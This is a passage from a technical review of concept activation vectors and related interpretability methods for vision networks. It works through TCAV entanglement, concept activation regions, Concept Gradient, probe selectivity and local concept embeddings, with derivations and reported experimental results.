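$$a^+ \cdot v_{c_1} > a^- \cdot v_{c_1} \quad \text{for every } a^+ \in A^+ \text{ and every } a^- \in A^-.$$

A CAV for "red" is entangled with "triangle" only if every triangle picture lies further along it than every negative picture. With 50 examples on each side, that is 2,500 comparisons, and a single reversal breaks the condition, so the red CAV would have to separate triangles from negatives perfectly. Nicolson and colleagues also require a CAV to meet this condition for its own concept, and at the accuracies they report as typical, many CAVs would fail that too.

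The misleading CAV in the example above isn't entangled by this definition. Pictures with the second concept have values of 1.1 and −0.9 along it, and pictures without it have 0.9 and −1.1. The condition fails because −0.9 is less than 0.9. If all four combinations are equally common, the inequality holds for three in four pairs of a picture with the concept and one without, compared with one in two by chance. That share would be a more useful measure than an all-or-nothing condition. In their experiments, Nicolson and colleagues in fact look at cosines and the distribution of the dot products.

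### Red triangles

Elements is a synthetic dataset made for studying entanglement under controlled conditions. In its simple version, each picture contains four objects, and each object has one of three colours, one of four shapes and one of three textures. The 69 classes are combinations of two or three of these concepts, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted red squares", and a picture can belong to several classes at once.

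They trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the dataset that differ only in how strongly "red" and "triangle" are associated. For each network they fitted 30 CAVs per concept, each with a different set of random negatives, and averaged the cosines. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated cosine that the difference of means would produce if the network stored every colour and shape at right angles and with equal strength, and if all permitted colour-shape pairs were equally common.

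| Version | Rule | Reported cosine between "red" and "triangle" | Calculated cosine, separate storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | every combination is equally likely | no positive association | 0 |
| E2 | only triangles can be red | small and positive | 0.82 |
| E3 | red and triangle only occur together | close to the cosine between two CAVs for the same concept | 1 |

The dot products with the red CAV follow the same pattern. In E1, they are about the same for triangle pictures as for random pictures. In E2 and E3, they are higher for triangle pictures.

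The calculated column assumes that the network keeps the concepts apart, but its values still rise because of the probe dataset. The positive examples for "red" are pictures in which all four objects are red, with shapes and textures that occur in that version of Elements. In E2 every red object is a triangle, so the analyst fits the red CAV to pictures of red triangles. In E3 the positive examples for "red" and "triangle" are the same kind of picture, so the two CAVs would match whatever the network did. Nicolson and colleagues used linear classifiers, which can identify red without using shape, and this may be why their cosine for E2 is much smaller than 0.82. The trend in the cosines therefore shows that the CAVs are entangled, but it doesn't show that the network entangles the concepts.

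Photographs can have the same problem. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the CAV for "hedge" was among the most similar to the CAV for "sidewalk". Nicolson and colleagues point out that many of the hedges in their example images stood next to a path or road.

They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". Colour doesn't matter for this class, so "red" should have a low or insignificant score. In E1 it did, and only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In E2, "red" also had a high score. Yet 2,374 of the 5,000 test pictures contained striped triangles, and the model misclassified none of them. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the model is unlikely to use red for this class, and that the association between the CAVs made the score misleadingly high.

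### Does the model use red?

The model's perfect record shows that it doesn't need red, since otherwise it would have missed the green and blue striped triangles. But it could still use red. Every red object in E2 is a triangle, so counting redness as evidence for a triangle would never cause a mistake.

For example, take only striped objects, and let $T$ be 1 for a triangle and $R$ be 1 for a red object, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model reports a striped triangle whenever

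$$2T + 2R - 1 > 0.$$

A green triangle gives 1, a red triangle gives 3 and a green circle gives −1, all correct. A red circle gives 1, which is wrong, but E2 contains no red circles, so the model still gets every test picture right. The model does use red, so its high TCAV score for "red" would be accurate.

Elements has a safeguard against such shortcuts, but it is weaker in E2. Nicolson and colleagues argue that when there is a class for every combination of concepts, an accurate model must represent the concepts separately, so the experimenter knows how each concept affects the output. But E2 leaves out classes such as "red circles", which would have forced the model to distinguish red from triangular. Nicolson and colleagues also note that the low scores they expected depend on the model using each concept correctly.

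A third possibility is that the network stores red and triangle in overlapping directions, and the head reads the triangle direction. Adding red to a picture would then raise the output for "striped triangles", even if the CAV for red were exactly right. The model does respond to red in this case, but only as a side effect of how it stores triangles.

So at least three things could explain the high score: a CAV that leans towards "triangle", a shortcut through red, or overlapping storage. The first is very plausible, because the positives for "red" were all triangles, and the opening calculation shows that a small lean is enough. But neither the score nor the accuracy can rule out the other two. Testing the model on red striped circles would help, since a model that ignores colour should treat them like green ones. The experiment does support a weaker conclusion that still matters in practice: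 a high TCAV score for a concept doesn't show that the model uses it when a related concept could have produced the same score.

### Why the colours point apart

The experiments with Elements also produced the negative cosines between colour CAVs, and Nicolson and colleagues concluded from these that "red" also means "not blue". Their formal definition doesn't cover this entanglement, because it requires higher values for the second concept, not lower ones.

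In their larger version of Elements, with six colours and five shapes, the negative cosines were weaker. They suggest that this is because each group contains more concepts. A short derivation, which extends the earlier three-colour example to any number of colours, supports them on this point. Suppose there are $m$ equally common colours with mean activations $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_m$, and the random negatives average out to the overall mean $\bar\mu$. The difference of means gives $v_i = \mu_i - \bar\mu$, and these vectors add up to zero. If they all have the same length $r$ and an average cosine of $\bar c$, then

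$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 = m r^2 + m(m-1)\, r^2\, \bar c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar c = -\frac{1}{m-1}.$$

The average is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Apart from the equal lengths, this assumes nothing about how the network arranges the colours. The negative average comes from subtracting the same mean from every colour. A linear classifier won't necessarily give exactly these values, but it too has to separate red from a mixture of all the colours.

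The negative cosines also affect TCAV scores, since a step along the red CAV moves the activations away from blue. A low score for "red" in a class of blue objects may mean that red itself counts against the class, or only that the step reduced blue.

### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues also tried their checks on a classifier that detects melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. They fitted CAVs for concepts that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, and for possible confounders that should not affect the diagnosis, such as a ruler or dark corners in the picture.

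The CAVs for the medical concepts were trained with two kinds of negatives. Random pictures gave CAVs with poor accuracy, so the second set used pictures labeled as lacking the concept. The TCAV scores still looked good. Irregular features had high scores for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. Many scores agreed across layers, and they were much the same with either set of negatives.

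The cosines were less reassuring, because with the "absent" negatives, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative cosines with those for all other concepts. The pattern disappeared with random negatives, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives caused it. If those negatives are lesions without visible vessels, both CAVs point partly towards "has visible vessels". An analyst who uses the "regular" CAV to measure regularity is then partly measuring whether vessels are visible at all.

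They conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful TCAV scores. One set is too inaccurate, and the other doesn't seem to represent the concepts it is labeled with. This conclusion seems right, and it is uncomfortable for anyone who judges explanations by their agreement with expert opinion, because these scores did agree with it.

The CAVs for the confounders were accurate, but they left the confounders' influence on the model largely unclear. "Ruler" had a positive influence on the malignant class in one layer and a negative one in another, although the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point. There was weak evidence that the model is sensitive to dark corners.

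### Layers and positions

The ruler result is an example of layer inconsistency, another of the three properties that Nicolson and colleagues studied. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns activations $a$ in one layer into activations in a later one. Two CAVs, $v$ in the first layer and $w$ in the later one, are consistent if a step along either has the same effect for every input:

$$f(a + v) = f(a) + w.$$

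A ReLU is enough to prevent this. With $v = 1$, an activation of 2 rises to 3 both before and after the ReLU, so $w$ would have to be 1. An activation of −3 rises to −2, but the ReLU outputs 0 for both, so $w$ would have to be 0. Nicolson and colleagues proved that consistent vectors exist only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a periodic one. In the ResNet50, even vectors that they optimized to be consistent across layers were not exactly consistent. Ordinary CAVs were less consistent than these vectors but more consistent than CAVs trained on random pictures.

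This means that "striped" in one layer and "striped" in another may label different things. Nicolson and colleagues speculate that the vectors represent different components of a concept. Images they generated to match the "car" CAVs showed box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognizable parts of cars for later ones. TCAV scores can therefore differ between layers. In the ResNet50, "striped" positively influenced "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but had no detectable influence in earlier ones, although its CAVs were more than 96 per cent accurate in every layer tested.

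To see how common such conflicts are, they measured how much the significant scores for a given class and concept agree in direction across layers, where higher values mean more agreement. The average was 0.841 for the simple version of Elements and 0.868 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. However, 158 of the 690 combinations of class and concept in Elements scored below 0.5, as did 13 of the 96 in ImageNet.

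He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) report in *GCAV* that some layers give "dotted" and "zigzagged" high scores for the class "zebra". They combine the CAVs from all layers into one vector and map it back to each layer, which makes the scores much more consistent across layers. However, training directly penalizes differences between the layers' scores, so some of this improvement is by design. If the CAVs in every layer were skewed toward the same other concept, the combined vector would be too, and the analyst would see consistent scores for the wrong concept.

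A CAV can also encode where in the picture a concept appears. In a convolutional layer each activation belongs to a position, so an analyst can arrange the CAV as a grid and compute the length of the part at each position, which Nicolson and colleagues call the spatial norm. When all the positive examples had stripes on the left, the norms were large on the left and near zero on the right, so a TCAV score from this vector depends almost entirely on the left side of the picture.

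This can also happen by accident. In the melanoma study, the CAV for "dark borders" was concentrated at the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the example pictures improved the CAV's accuracy but barely changed the pattern, which suggests that the network itself encodes dark borders unevenly.

Position can be useful when the analyst controls it. Nicolson and colleagues trained a model on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while CAVs for the same concepts on the right often didn't differ significantly from random CAVs. The comparison showed that the model's response to these concepts depends on their position, which a single CAV for "striped" would not have revealed.

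### Checks before trusting a score

Nicolson and colleagues recommend one check for each property: fitting CAVs in several layers, verifying that the CAVs of related concepts are related as expected, and plotting the spatial norms. They also warn that a positive TCAV score may be due to entanglement. The checks take little effort, but in a review of papers that apply CAVs to medical images and standard vision datasets, they found almost none that had examined any of the three properties. The exceptions had fitted CAVs in more than one layer.

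The check for entanglement is the weakest of the three. It works only for concepts the analyst thought to include, and it can miss a small overlap that is enough to produce a false score. In the opening example, the cosine between $v_1$ and $u_2$ is about 0.1, which would alarm few people, but the false score is 1. Comparing the sizes of the sensitivities would be more informative, because the class responds ten times as strongly to a step along $u_2$.

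The check can still be worth running, as in the melanoma study, where the cosines made it possible to see a problem that was not visible in the scores. Nicolson and colleagues write that the three properties "do not imply that CAVs should not be used", and they see the properties partly as a way to learn about a model, as in the test with left and right. Their position is reasonable if the analyst has examined the CAV's probe dataset for related concepts, but it is harder to defend if the only evidence for the CAV is high accuracy and a significant score.

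## What if no flat boundary separates the concept?

A classifier can separate all its classes with flat boundaries even when no flat boundary separates a concept that some of them share. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a network that recognizes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The head after its last hidden layer is linear up to the final conversion into probabilities, with weights $\alpha_k$ and an offset $\beta_k$ for each class $k$. The network therefore prefers "tiger" to "lion" when

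$$(\alpha_{\text{tiger}} - \alpha_{\text{lion}})\cdot h + (\beta_{\text{tiger}} - \beta_{\text{lion}}) > 0.$$

The points where this expression equals zero form a hyperplane, so an accurate network has to place tigers and lions on opposite sides of it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that classes become easier to separate linearly from layer to layer, and attributes this to the constraint at the last layer. Training puts no such constraint on "striped", because it isn't one of the training labels.

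### Stripes on a diagonal

In the simplest case, the layer has two neurons, and each class forms a tight cluster around one corner of a square.

| Class | Striped? | Activations | Head's output for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | yes | (1, 1) | $h_1 + h_2$ |
| Zebra | yes | (−1, −1) | $-h_1 - h_2$ |
| Lion | no | (1, −1) | $h_1 - h_2$ |
| Cow | no | (−1, 1) | $-h_1 + h_2$ |

Each output is 2 at its own corner and 0 or −2 at the others, so this head classifies every picture correctly. The line $h_1 + h_2 = 1$ separates the tigers from the other classes, and a similar line separates each of the other classes from the rest.

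No line separates the striped animals from the rest. Suppose one did, with $v\cdot h + b$ positive for tigers and zebras and negative for lions and cows. Tigers and zebras are at opposite corners of the square and cancel, so the average of the expression over them is $b$, which must be positive. The same argument for lions and cows makes $b$ negative, which is a contradiction. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses the general rule that a hyperplane strictly separates two finite sets of points exactly when their convex hulls don't meet. The convex hull of a set is the smallest shape without dents that contains it. Here the hulls are the two diagonals of the square, which cross at the centre.

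The difference of means is zero, since striped and unstriped animals both average (0, 0). A linear classifier can still get three corners right, for example by classifying only the tigers as striped. Its 75 per cent accuracy isn't far below the 80 to 95 per cent that analysts usually get.

An unbalanced probe dataset gives a vector that looks more meaningful than it is. If 60 of 100 striped pictures show tigers and 40 show zebras, the positives average (0.2, 0.2). If the negatives average zero, the "striped" CAV points directly toward the tigers, so the TCAV score of "striped" is 1 for tigers and 0 for zebras.

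The example depends on all four clusters lying in one plane. If a third neuron moved one cluster out of that plane, a flat boundary could split the four in any way. More generally, a layer with $d$ dimensions can hold up to $d+1$ tight clusters that a flat boundary can split in every possible way. A concept made up of whole classes is therefore most likely to fail the separability assumption in a narrow layer. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a layer of 2,048 units for 200 bird species, which is more than wide enough, and a layer of five units for ten digits, which is too narrow to allow every grouping.

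### Concept activation regions

No straight line separates the striped animals in the square from the others, but they still form clusters of their own. Crabbé and van der Schaar take such clusters as a sign that the network encodes the concept. Under their smoothness assumption, the latent space divides into a region where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent, and two nearby points in a densely populated part lie in the same region. Linear separability is the special case in which the border is flat.

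To find the region, they measure closeness with a kernel $\kappa(h, h')$, a function that grows as two points get closer. The concept density at a point is its average closeness to the $N$ positive examples minus its average closeness to the $N$ negative ones:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^-)$$

Their usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\kappa(h,h') = e^{-\gamma^2\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. Take $\gamma = 1$ and one example at each corner of the square. The tiger corner has a squared distance of 0 from the tiger, 8 from the zebra, and 4 from both the lion and the cow, so

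$$\rho(1,1) = \frac{1 + e^{-8}}{2} - \frac{e^{-4} + e^{-4}}{2} \approx 0.500 - 0.018 = 0.482.$$

The density is the same at the zebra corner and −0.482 at the other two. It is positive wherever $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the same sign, so the region for "striped" is two opposite quarters of the plane. With the linear kernel $\kappa(h,h') = h\cdot h'$, the formula reduces to $h\cdot(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, the reading along the difference of means, which is zero everywhere in this example.

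Computing the density requires a comparison with every example. For the region itself, Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore fit a support vector classifier, which places a point inside the region when

$$\sum_n a_n^+\,\kappa(h, h_n^+) - \sum_n a_n^-\,\kappa(h, h_n^-) + \beta > 0.$$

The fitting sets many of the weights $a_n$ to zero, so only some of the examples affect the region. TCAR is the counterpart of TCAV for regions. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures with a positive sensitivity to the concept, while the TCAR score is the share whose activations fall inside the region. In the square, "striped" has a TCAR score of 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows.

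The density can also be used to make saliency maps for a single concept. An ordinary attribution method scores each pixel by how much it contributes to a network's output. Crabbé and van der Schaar apply such a method to $\rho(g(x))$ instead, which shows the pixels that make a picture count as striped. Their experiments use Integrated Gradients, whose pixel scores add up to the density minus its value for a baseline picture, such as a black or blurred one. For handwritten digits, the scores for "loop" and "curvature" had a correlation of 0.71, which makes sense because loops are curved. For birds, some maps for breast colour highlighted pixels outside the breast.

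They also prove that the explanations stay the same under isometries, which are transformations that preserve all distances, such as rotations and shifts. If someone rotates the latent space and adjusts the head to compensate, the network still computes the same function. A radial kernel depends only on the distance between two points, so an isometry doesn't change its values. The density and the classifier depend on the activations only through those values, so they don't change either.

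This is a reasonable requirement, but a CAV from the difference of means meets it too: a rotation turns the vector and the gradient together and leaves their dot product unchanged. Neither the proof nor the property extends to rescaling. Suppose someone divides the first neuron's activations by 10 and multiplies the head's weights for it by 10. The outputs stay the same, but the density at the tiger corner falls from 0.48 to 0.02 unless the analyst adjusts the kernel. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that a family of probes should be stable under changes of coordinates that leave the network's computation intact. (A probe is a classifier that someone trains to read a property from a network's activations.)

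### What the CAR experiments measured

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their method in 2022 on three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), heartbeat recordings (ECG) and bird photographs (CUB). For each concept, they fitted a Gaussian-kernel classifier and a linear one to 200 positives and 200 negatives, then tested both on 100 held-out examples. The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate, especially in the deeper layers. They attribute this to layer size, since linear separation is easier in the larger layers near the input, whereas the last hidden layer of their digit network has only five units. For a ResNet50 trained on the birds, the difference at the last hidden layer was small, with 89 per cent accuracy for the kernel classifier and 87 per cent for the linear one.

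They then computed TCAR and TCAV scores at the last hidden layer for every pair of class and concept. They judged each score against the proportion of the class's pictures that have the concept, according to human labels.

| | MNIST | ECG | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 digits | normal, abnormal | 200 species |
| Concepts | 4, such as "loop" | 4 types of abnormal beat | 112 visual attributes |
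| Correlation of TCAR with true proportion | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Correlation of TCAV with true proportion | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Some TCAV scores were plainly odd, linking American crows with yellow wings and failing to link the digit 2 with curvature. TCAR held up well, with a correlation of 0.90 when every digit carried a small perturbation designed to fool the network and 0.82 when the birds had random backgrounds. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the models learn the concepts as intended, despite what the TCAV scores suggest.

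But judging scores against the true proportions favours TCAR, because an accurate detector of the concept will reproduce those proportions whatever the head does with the concept. TCAV instead measures how the output responds to a step along the concept vector. Suppose every cow picture shows grass and the network ignores grass. A correct TCAR score would be 1, matching the true proportion, but a correct TCAV score shouldn't differ from chance.

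TCAV is also poorly suited to matching a proportion at this layer, because with two classes and a linear head its score can only be 0 or 1, even for a type of beat that makes up a small part of the abnormal class.

The digit labels make the test even easier. Every 8 counts as having a loop and every 1 as not having one, so a classifier that can tell the digits apart needs only a list of which digits have loops. A correlation of 1.00 therefore doesn't show that the layer represents loops as something separate from digits. It would have been fairer to score each class by the share of its pictures on the positive side of the linear boundary, because the two methods would then have differed only in the shape of the boundary.

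The paper's medical case doesn't test curved regions, because the kernel was linear and so each region had a flat border, as with a CAV. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. They asked whether the network had discovered the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. Classifiers on the last hidden layer recognized the grades with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy, which the researchers took as strong evidence that it had. However, the grade is a simple function of two Gleason scores, which pathologists assign to the tumour and which the network receives as inputs. Grade 2, for example, means a primary score of 3 and a secondary score of 4. A classifier could therefore recover the grade even from a layer that merely passed these scores on.

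### Concept Gradient

A curved boundary doesn't force an analyst to give up on sensitivity. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace the CAV with a differentiable function $c(h)$ that predicts how strongly the concept is present. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is then

$$\text{CG}_k(h) = \frac{\nabla c(h)\cdot \nabla l_k(h)}{\lVert \nabla c(h)\rVert^2}.$$

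For a layer with one neuron, the chain rule gives this as the change in output per unit of activation divided by the change in the concept per unit of activation. With many neurons, different changes to the activations can raise the concept by the same amount but affect the output differently. Bai and colleagues choose the smallest such change, which follows $\nabla c$. A small step of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction raises the concept by $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla c\rVert$ and the output by $\varepsilon\,\nabla c\cdot\nabla l_k / \lVert\nabla c\rVert$. Dividing the change in output by the change in the concept gives the formula above.

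If the concept function is linear, $c(h) = v\cdot h + b$, its gradient is $v$ everywhere and

$$\text{CG}_k(h) = \frac{v\cdot\nabla l_k(h)}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

This is the ordinary CAV sensitivity divided by a positive number, so the signs, and with them the TCAV scores, are the same.

In the square, the function $c(h) = h_1 h_2$ equals 1 for striped animals and −1 for the others. Its gradient is $(h_2, h_1)$, which is (1, 1) at the tiger corner and (−1, −1) at the zebra corner. Each striped class therefore has a sensitivity to stripes of $2/2 = 1$ at its own corner. No single vector could give this result, because the direction of "more striped" for tigers is opposite to that for zebras. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest something similar in an appendix, using the gradient of the concept density as a local CAV.

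To obtain $c$ in practice, the analyst fine-tunes a copy of the network to predict the concepts. They first retrain only the last layer, then more and more layers until accuracy stops improving.

Bai and colleagues first tested Concept Gradient on a small problem with a known answer. Each of the two concepts was the sine of one input, and the output was a weighted sum of the concepts, so the correct sensitivities were the weights. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs in three hidden layers. This is good evidence for the method, though the problem was very simple.

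They also used the bird photographs. For each photograph, they ranked the 112 attributes by importance and measured what share of those present in the photograph ranked in the top 30 (recall).

| Network | Concept Gradient | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ResNet50 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| VGG16 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

(The paper's introduction gives the advantage as 6 per cent, which doesn't fit these figures.) Recall has the same weakness as the true proportions in the CAR experiments. A method gets credit for ranking attributes that are in the picture, whether or not the network relies on them.

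The results also depend heavily on the concept function. When the explained network was an Inception v3 and gradients were taken at the input, recall was 0.87 with another Inception v3 as the concept function, but 0.54 with a ResNet50 and 0.49 with a VGG16. Recall was only 0.58 with an Inception v3 whose training started from general-purpose weights instead of the explained network's own, although it still predicted the concepts with 92 per cent accuracy. Bai and colleagues suggest that different architectures use the input differently, which is plausible. But an analyst could then get a different explanation of the same network by choosing another reasonable concept function.

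A more modest approach keeps the single vector but fits it to the border between two concepts. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, pairs neighbouring examples from opposite sides, takes the direction from the negative to the positive example in each pair, and looks for the vector most similar to all these directions. In a digit classifier, a step along this vector usually raised the target digit's output more than a step along the CAV. But Walker still assumes that the concepts are linearly separable and that one vector can capture each concept. In the square, the four directions between neighbouring corners are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which cancel as the means do.

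### Can a flexible classifier find too much?

A classifier that can fit any arrangement of clusters may detect a concept that the network does not use in its computation. In the square, the head computes $h_1 + h_2$ for tigers and the negative of that for zebras, but it never computes whether an animal is striped. The region for "striped" is just the tiger and zebra clusters together, so it could equally be the region for "animals with five-letter names". An analyst would need other striped things, such as shirts, to tell the two concepts apart.

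*Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that a decoder may be able to identify objects from the retina's signals, but that doesn't mean the retina recognizes objects. Neuroscientists call this extreme case "decoding from the retina".

Researchers have developed controls for part of this problem. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) compares a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task that only the probe could have learned. The difference is the probe's selectivity. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural-network probes of similar accuracy. Held-out examples, which Crabbé and van der Schaar used, also guard against probes that simply memorize their training examples. But neither control shows that the network uses the concept. Showing that requires a causal test.

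Keeping the classifier linear isn't a complete safeguard either. *Probing the Probes* describes linear probes trained without any examples of the concept. The positives were images that a standard probe had wrongly identified as containing it. These probes still averaged 74 per cent accuracy, against 81 per cent for the standard ones, and the average cosine between the two kinds of CAV was 0.62. Much of a standard probe's accuracy therefore seems to come from things that merely accompany the concept.

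Defenders of nonlinear probes point out that networks are nonlinear too. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports an argument that a probe should mirror the model's architecture, because that better reflects the information the model can use. This argument supports curved regions in early layers, because the layers after them are nonlinear, but counts against them at the last hidden layer, because only a linear head follows. Yet Crabbé and van der Schaar found that the kernel's advantage was largest in the deeper layers, and they compared TCAR with TCAV at the last hidden layer.

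The best-known evidence for a nonlinear representation comes from a language model trained on sequences of Othello moves, described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Nonlinear probes read the state of the board from the trained model's activations much more accurately than linear probes did. On a network with random weights, the nonlinear probes barely improved on the linear ones and had error rates of about 26 per cent, so the probes' flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

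Later work changed the interpretation, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) acknowledges. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work well if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. The geometry can be the same as in the square. Let $h_1$ be 1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let $h_2$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Black discs then lie on one diagonal and white discs on the other. A concept that fails the separability assumption may therefore be a combination of other concepts that the network encodes linearly. In that case, an analyst who fits a curved region to the concept will miss the simpler description.

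An explanation that can use arbitrarily flexible maps tells us nothing about the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for maps from a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm. They tested each map by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With sufficiently flexible maps, even language models with random weights, which can't do the task, passed perfectly. The paper also proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. A Gaussian kernel tested on held-out examples is far more constrained, but the result shows that choosing a constraint means assuming something about how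 the network stores information.

Researchers haven't agreed on how to constrain the probe. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a continuing split between those who want the simplest possible probe and those who want the most expressive one. Wenkmann and Garreau found that concept regions become more stable as analysts add random examples, much as vectors do, but a stable region may still describe the wrong concept. The benchmark *MAxBench* (2026) covers flat subspaces and curved shapes in language models. So far, it tests the curved shapes only on concepts with a natural order, such as days and years, and leaves unordered concepts such as animals to future work.

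## What if a concept is scattered and overlaps with others?

Because a concept activation region has a sharp border, a picture of a van falls either inside the region for "car" or outside it. Mikriukov and colleagues argue for describing a concept by a probability distribution instead. Such a distribution can have several peaks, one for each form the concept takes, and it can overlap with the distributions of other concepts. This drops both the single-direction and the non-overlap assumption. A common choice is the Gaussian mixture

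$$p(h \mid \text{car}) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

a sum of bell-shaped clouds, where cloud $k$ has centre $\mu_k$, spread $\Sigma_k$ and share $\pi_k$. Suppose the van's activations have a density of 0.2 under "car" and 0.3 under "truck", and the two concepts are equally common. The van then counts as a truck with probability $0.3/(0.2+0.3) = 0.6$. A sharp border would hide how close this is.

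### How one vector loses a sub-concept

Suppose a layer represents nearby cars by $u_1$ and distant cars by $u_2$, two perpendicular vectors of length 1, while pictures without cars average zero. If 90 of 100 car pictures show nearby cars, the difference of means is

$$v = 0.9\,u_1 + 0.1\,u_2.$$

Nearby cars have a value of 0.9 along this vector and distant cars only 0.1. The positives average 0.82, so a boundary halfway between the two groups lies at 0.41 and misses every distant car. The accuracy on a balanced set can still be 95 per cent. The vector $u_1 + u_2$ would detect both kinds of car but not distinguish them, since both have a value of 1 along it.

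Fitting many vectors to random subsets of the pictures doesn't recover the small group. Mikriukov and colleagues consider 100 pictures, 10 of which belong to a sub-concept, and draw 10 at random. The chance that at least seven of the drawn pictures belong to the sub-concept is less than one in a million. The repeated fits behind a TCAV score are even less likely to reveal the sub-concept, because they change only the negative examples.

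Some of the theory behind CAVs rules out sub-concepts by assumption. In a derivation for FastCAV, Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that the activations of the concept examples follow a single Gaussian. Schnoor and colleagues call it "highly realistic" that the values along a CAV are normally distributed within each group, but in the car example those values have two peaks. *ConEx* computes a single difference of means per concept and takes its negatives from image regions that show other concepts. If those regions include trucks, the subtraction also removes part of what cars and trucks have in common.

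### One vector per image

To keep rare forms of a concept from disappearing in an average, Mikriukov and colleagues fit a separate vector to each image, the local concept embedding (LoCE). They need a mask $c$ that marks the concept's pixels. As in Net2Vec, the prediction for each pixel is a weighted sum of the filters' maps $A_k(x)$, here resized to the resolution of the mask, with the vector $v$ as the weights:

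$$P(v; x) = \text{resize}\Big(\sum_k v_k\, A_k(x)\Big)$$

Pixels where the sigmoid $\sigma$ of this value exceeds 0.5 count as the concept. The loss for one image with $n$ pixels is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\alpha\,\sigma(P_{ij})\,c_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\big(1-\sigma(P_{ij})\big)(1-c_{ij})\Big], \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{|c|}{n},$$

where $|c|$ is the number of pixels in the mask. (The paper prints the loss without the minus sign, but minimizing that version would reward the opposite mask.) The weight $\alpha$ prevents the background from dominating. If a car covers 4 per cent of the image, each car pixel counts 0.96 and each background pixel 0.04, so the car and the background contribute equally. A prediction that leaves out the car altogether then gets only half of the best possible score, even though it is right about 96 per cent of the pixels.

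All weights start at zero, and the fitting runs for 50 rounds at a resolution of 100 by 100. The method also works for vision transformers, which process an image as a list of patches, once the analyst puts the patches back into a grid.

Net2Vec minimizes the same kind of loss over all images at once, so its vector has to separate every instance of the concept from every background, while a LoCE only has to separate the car in one picture from the rest of that picture. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore study the distribution of fitted LoCEs, not of the activations themselves.

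### From vectors to clusters

They group the vectors by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every vector on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variance within groups, until a single tree contains them all. For one concept, the analyst chooses by hand where to cut the tree. For several concepts together, a procedure works down from the top and keeps a branch as a cluster if more than 80 per cent of its vectors share a label, or if splitting it would leave pieces smaller than 5 per cent of the sample.

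The other way is to reduce the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together, and then fit a Gaussian mixture, choosing the number of components with a statistical criterion that penalizes extra ones. This makes the groups visible on a map, but Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction distorts information.

The average of a cluster's vectors can segment new images, which a single LoCE isn't expected to do. For overlap between concepts, they use a separation index. If $V_i$ is the set of vectors for concept $i$, it is

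$$\text{Separation}(i) = \frac{\text{smallest distance from a vector in } V_i \text{ to one of another concept}}{\text{average distance between vectors in } V_i}.$$

A similar index for two concepts divides the smallest distance between them by the largest distance within the combined set. Both indices depend on the closest pair, so one mislabelled object can bring them close to zero. To find outliers, the researchers add up each vector's distances to all others of the same concept and inspect the images with the largest totals.

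### Results in six vision models

Mikriukov and colleagues tested four classifiers (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN) and two object detectors (YOLOv5 and DETR). Their main dataset, MS COCO, provided 3,212 segmentations of 19 concepts, all of them people, vehicles or animals. They also used PASCAL VOC, with 20 concepts and simpler scenes, and 165 pictures of capybaras, which none of the models had seen in training.

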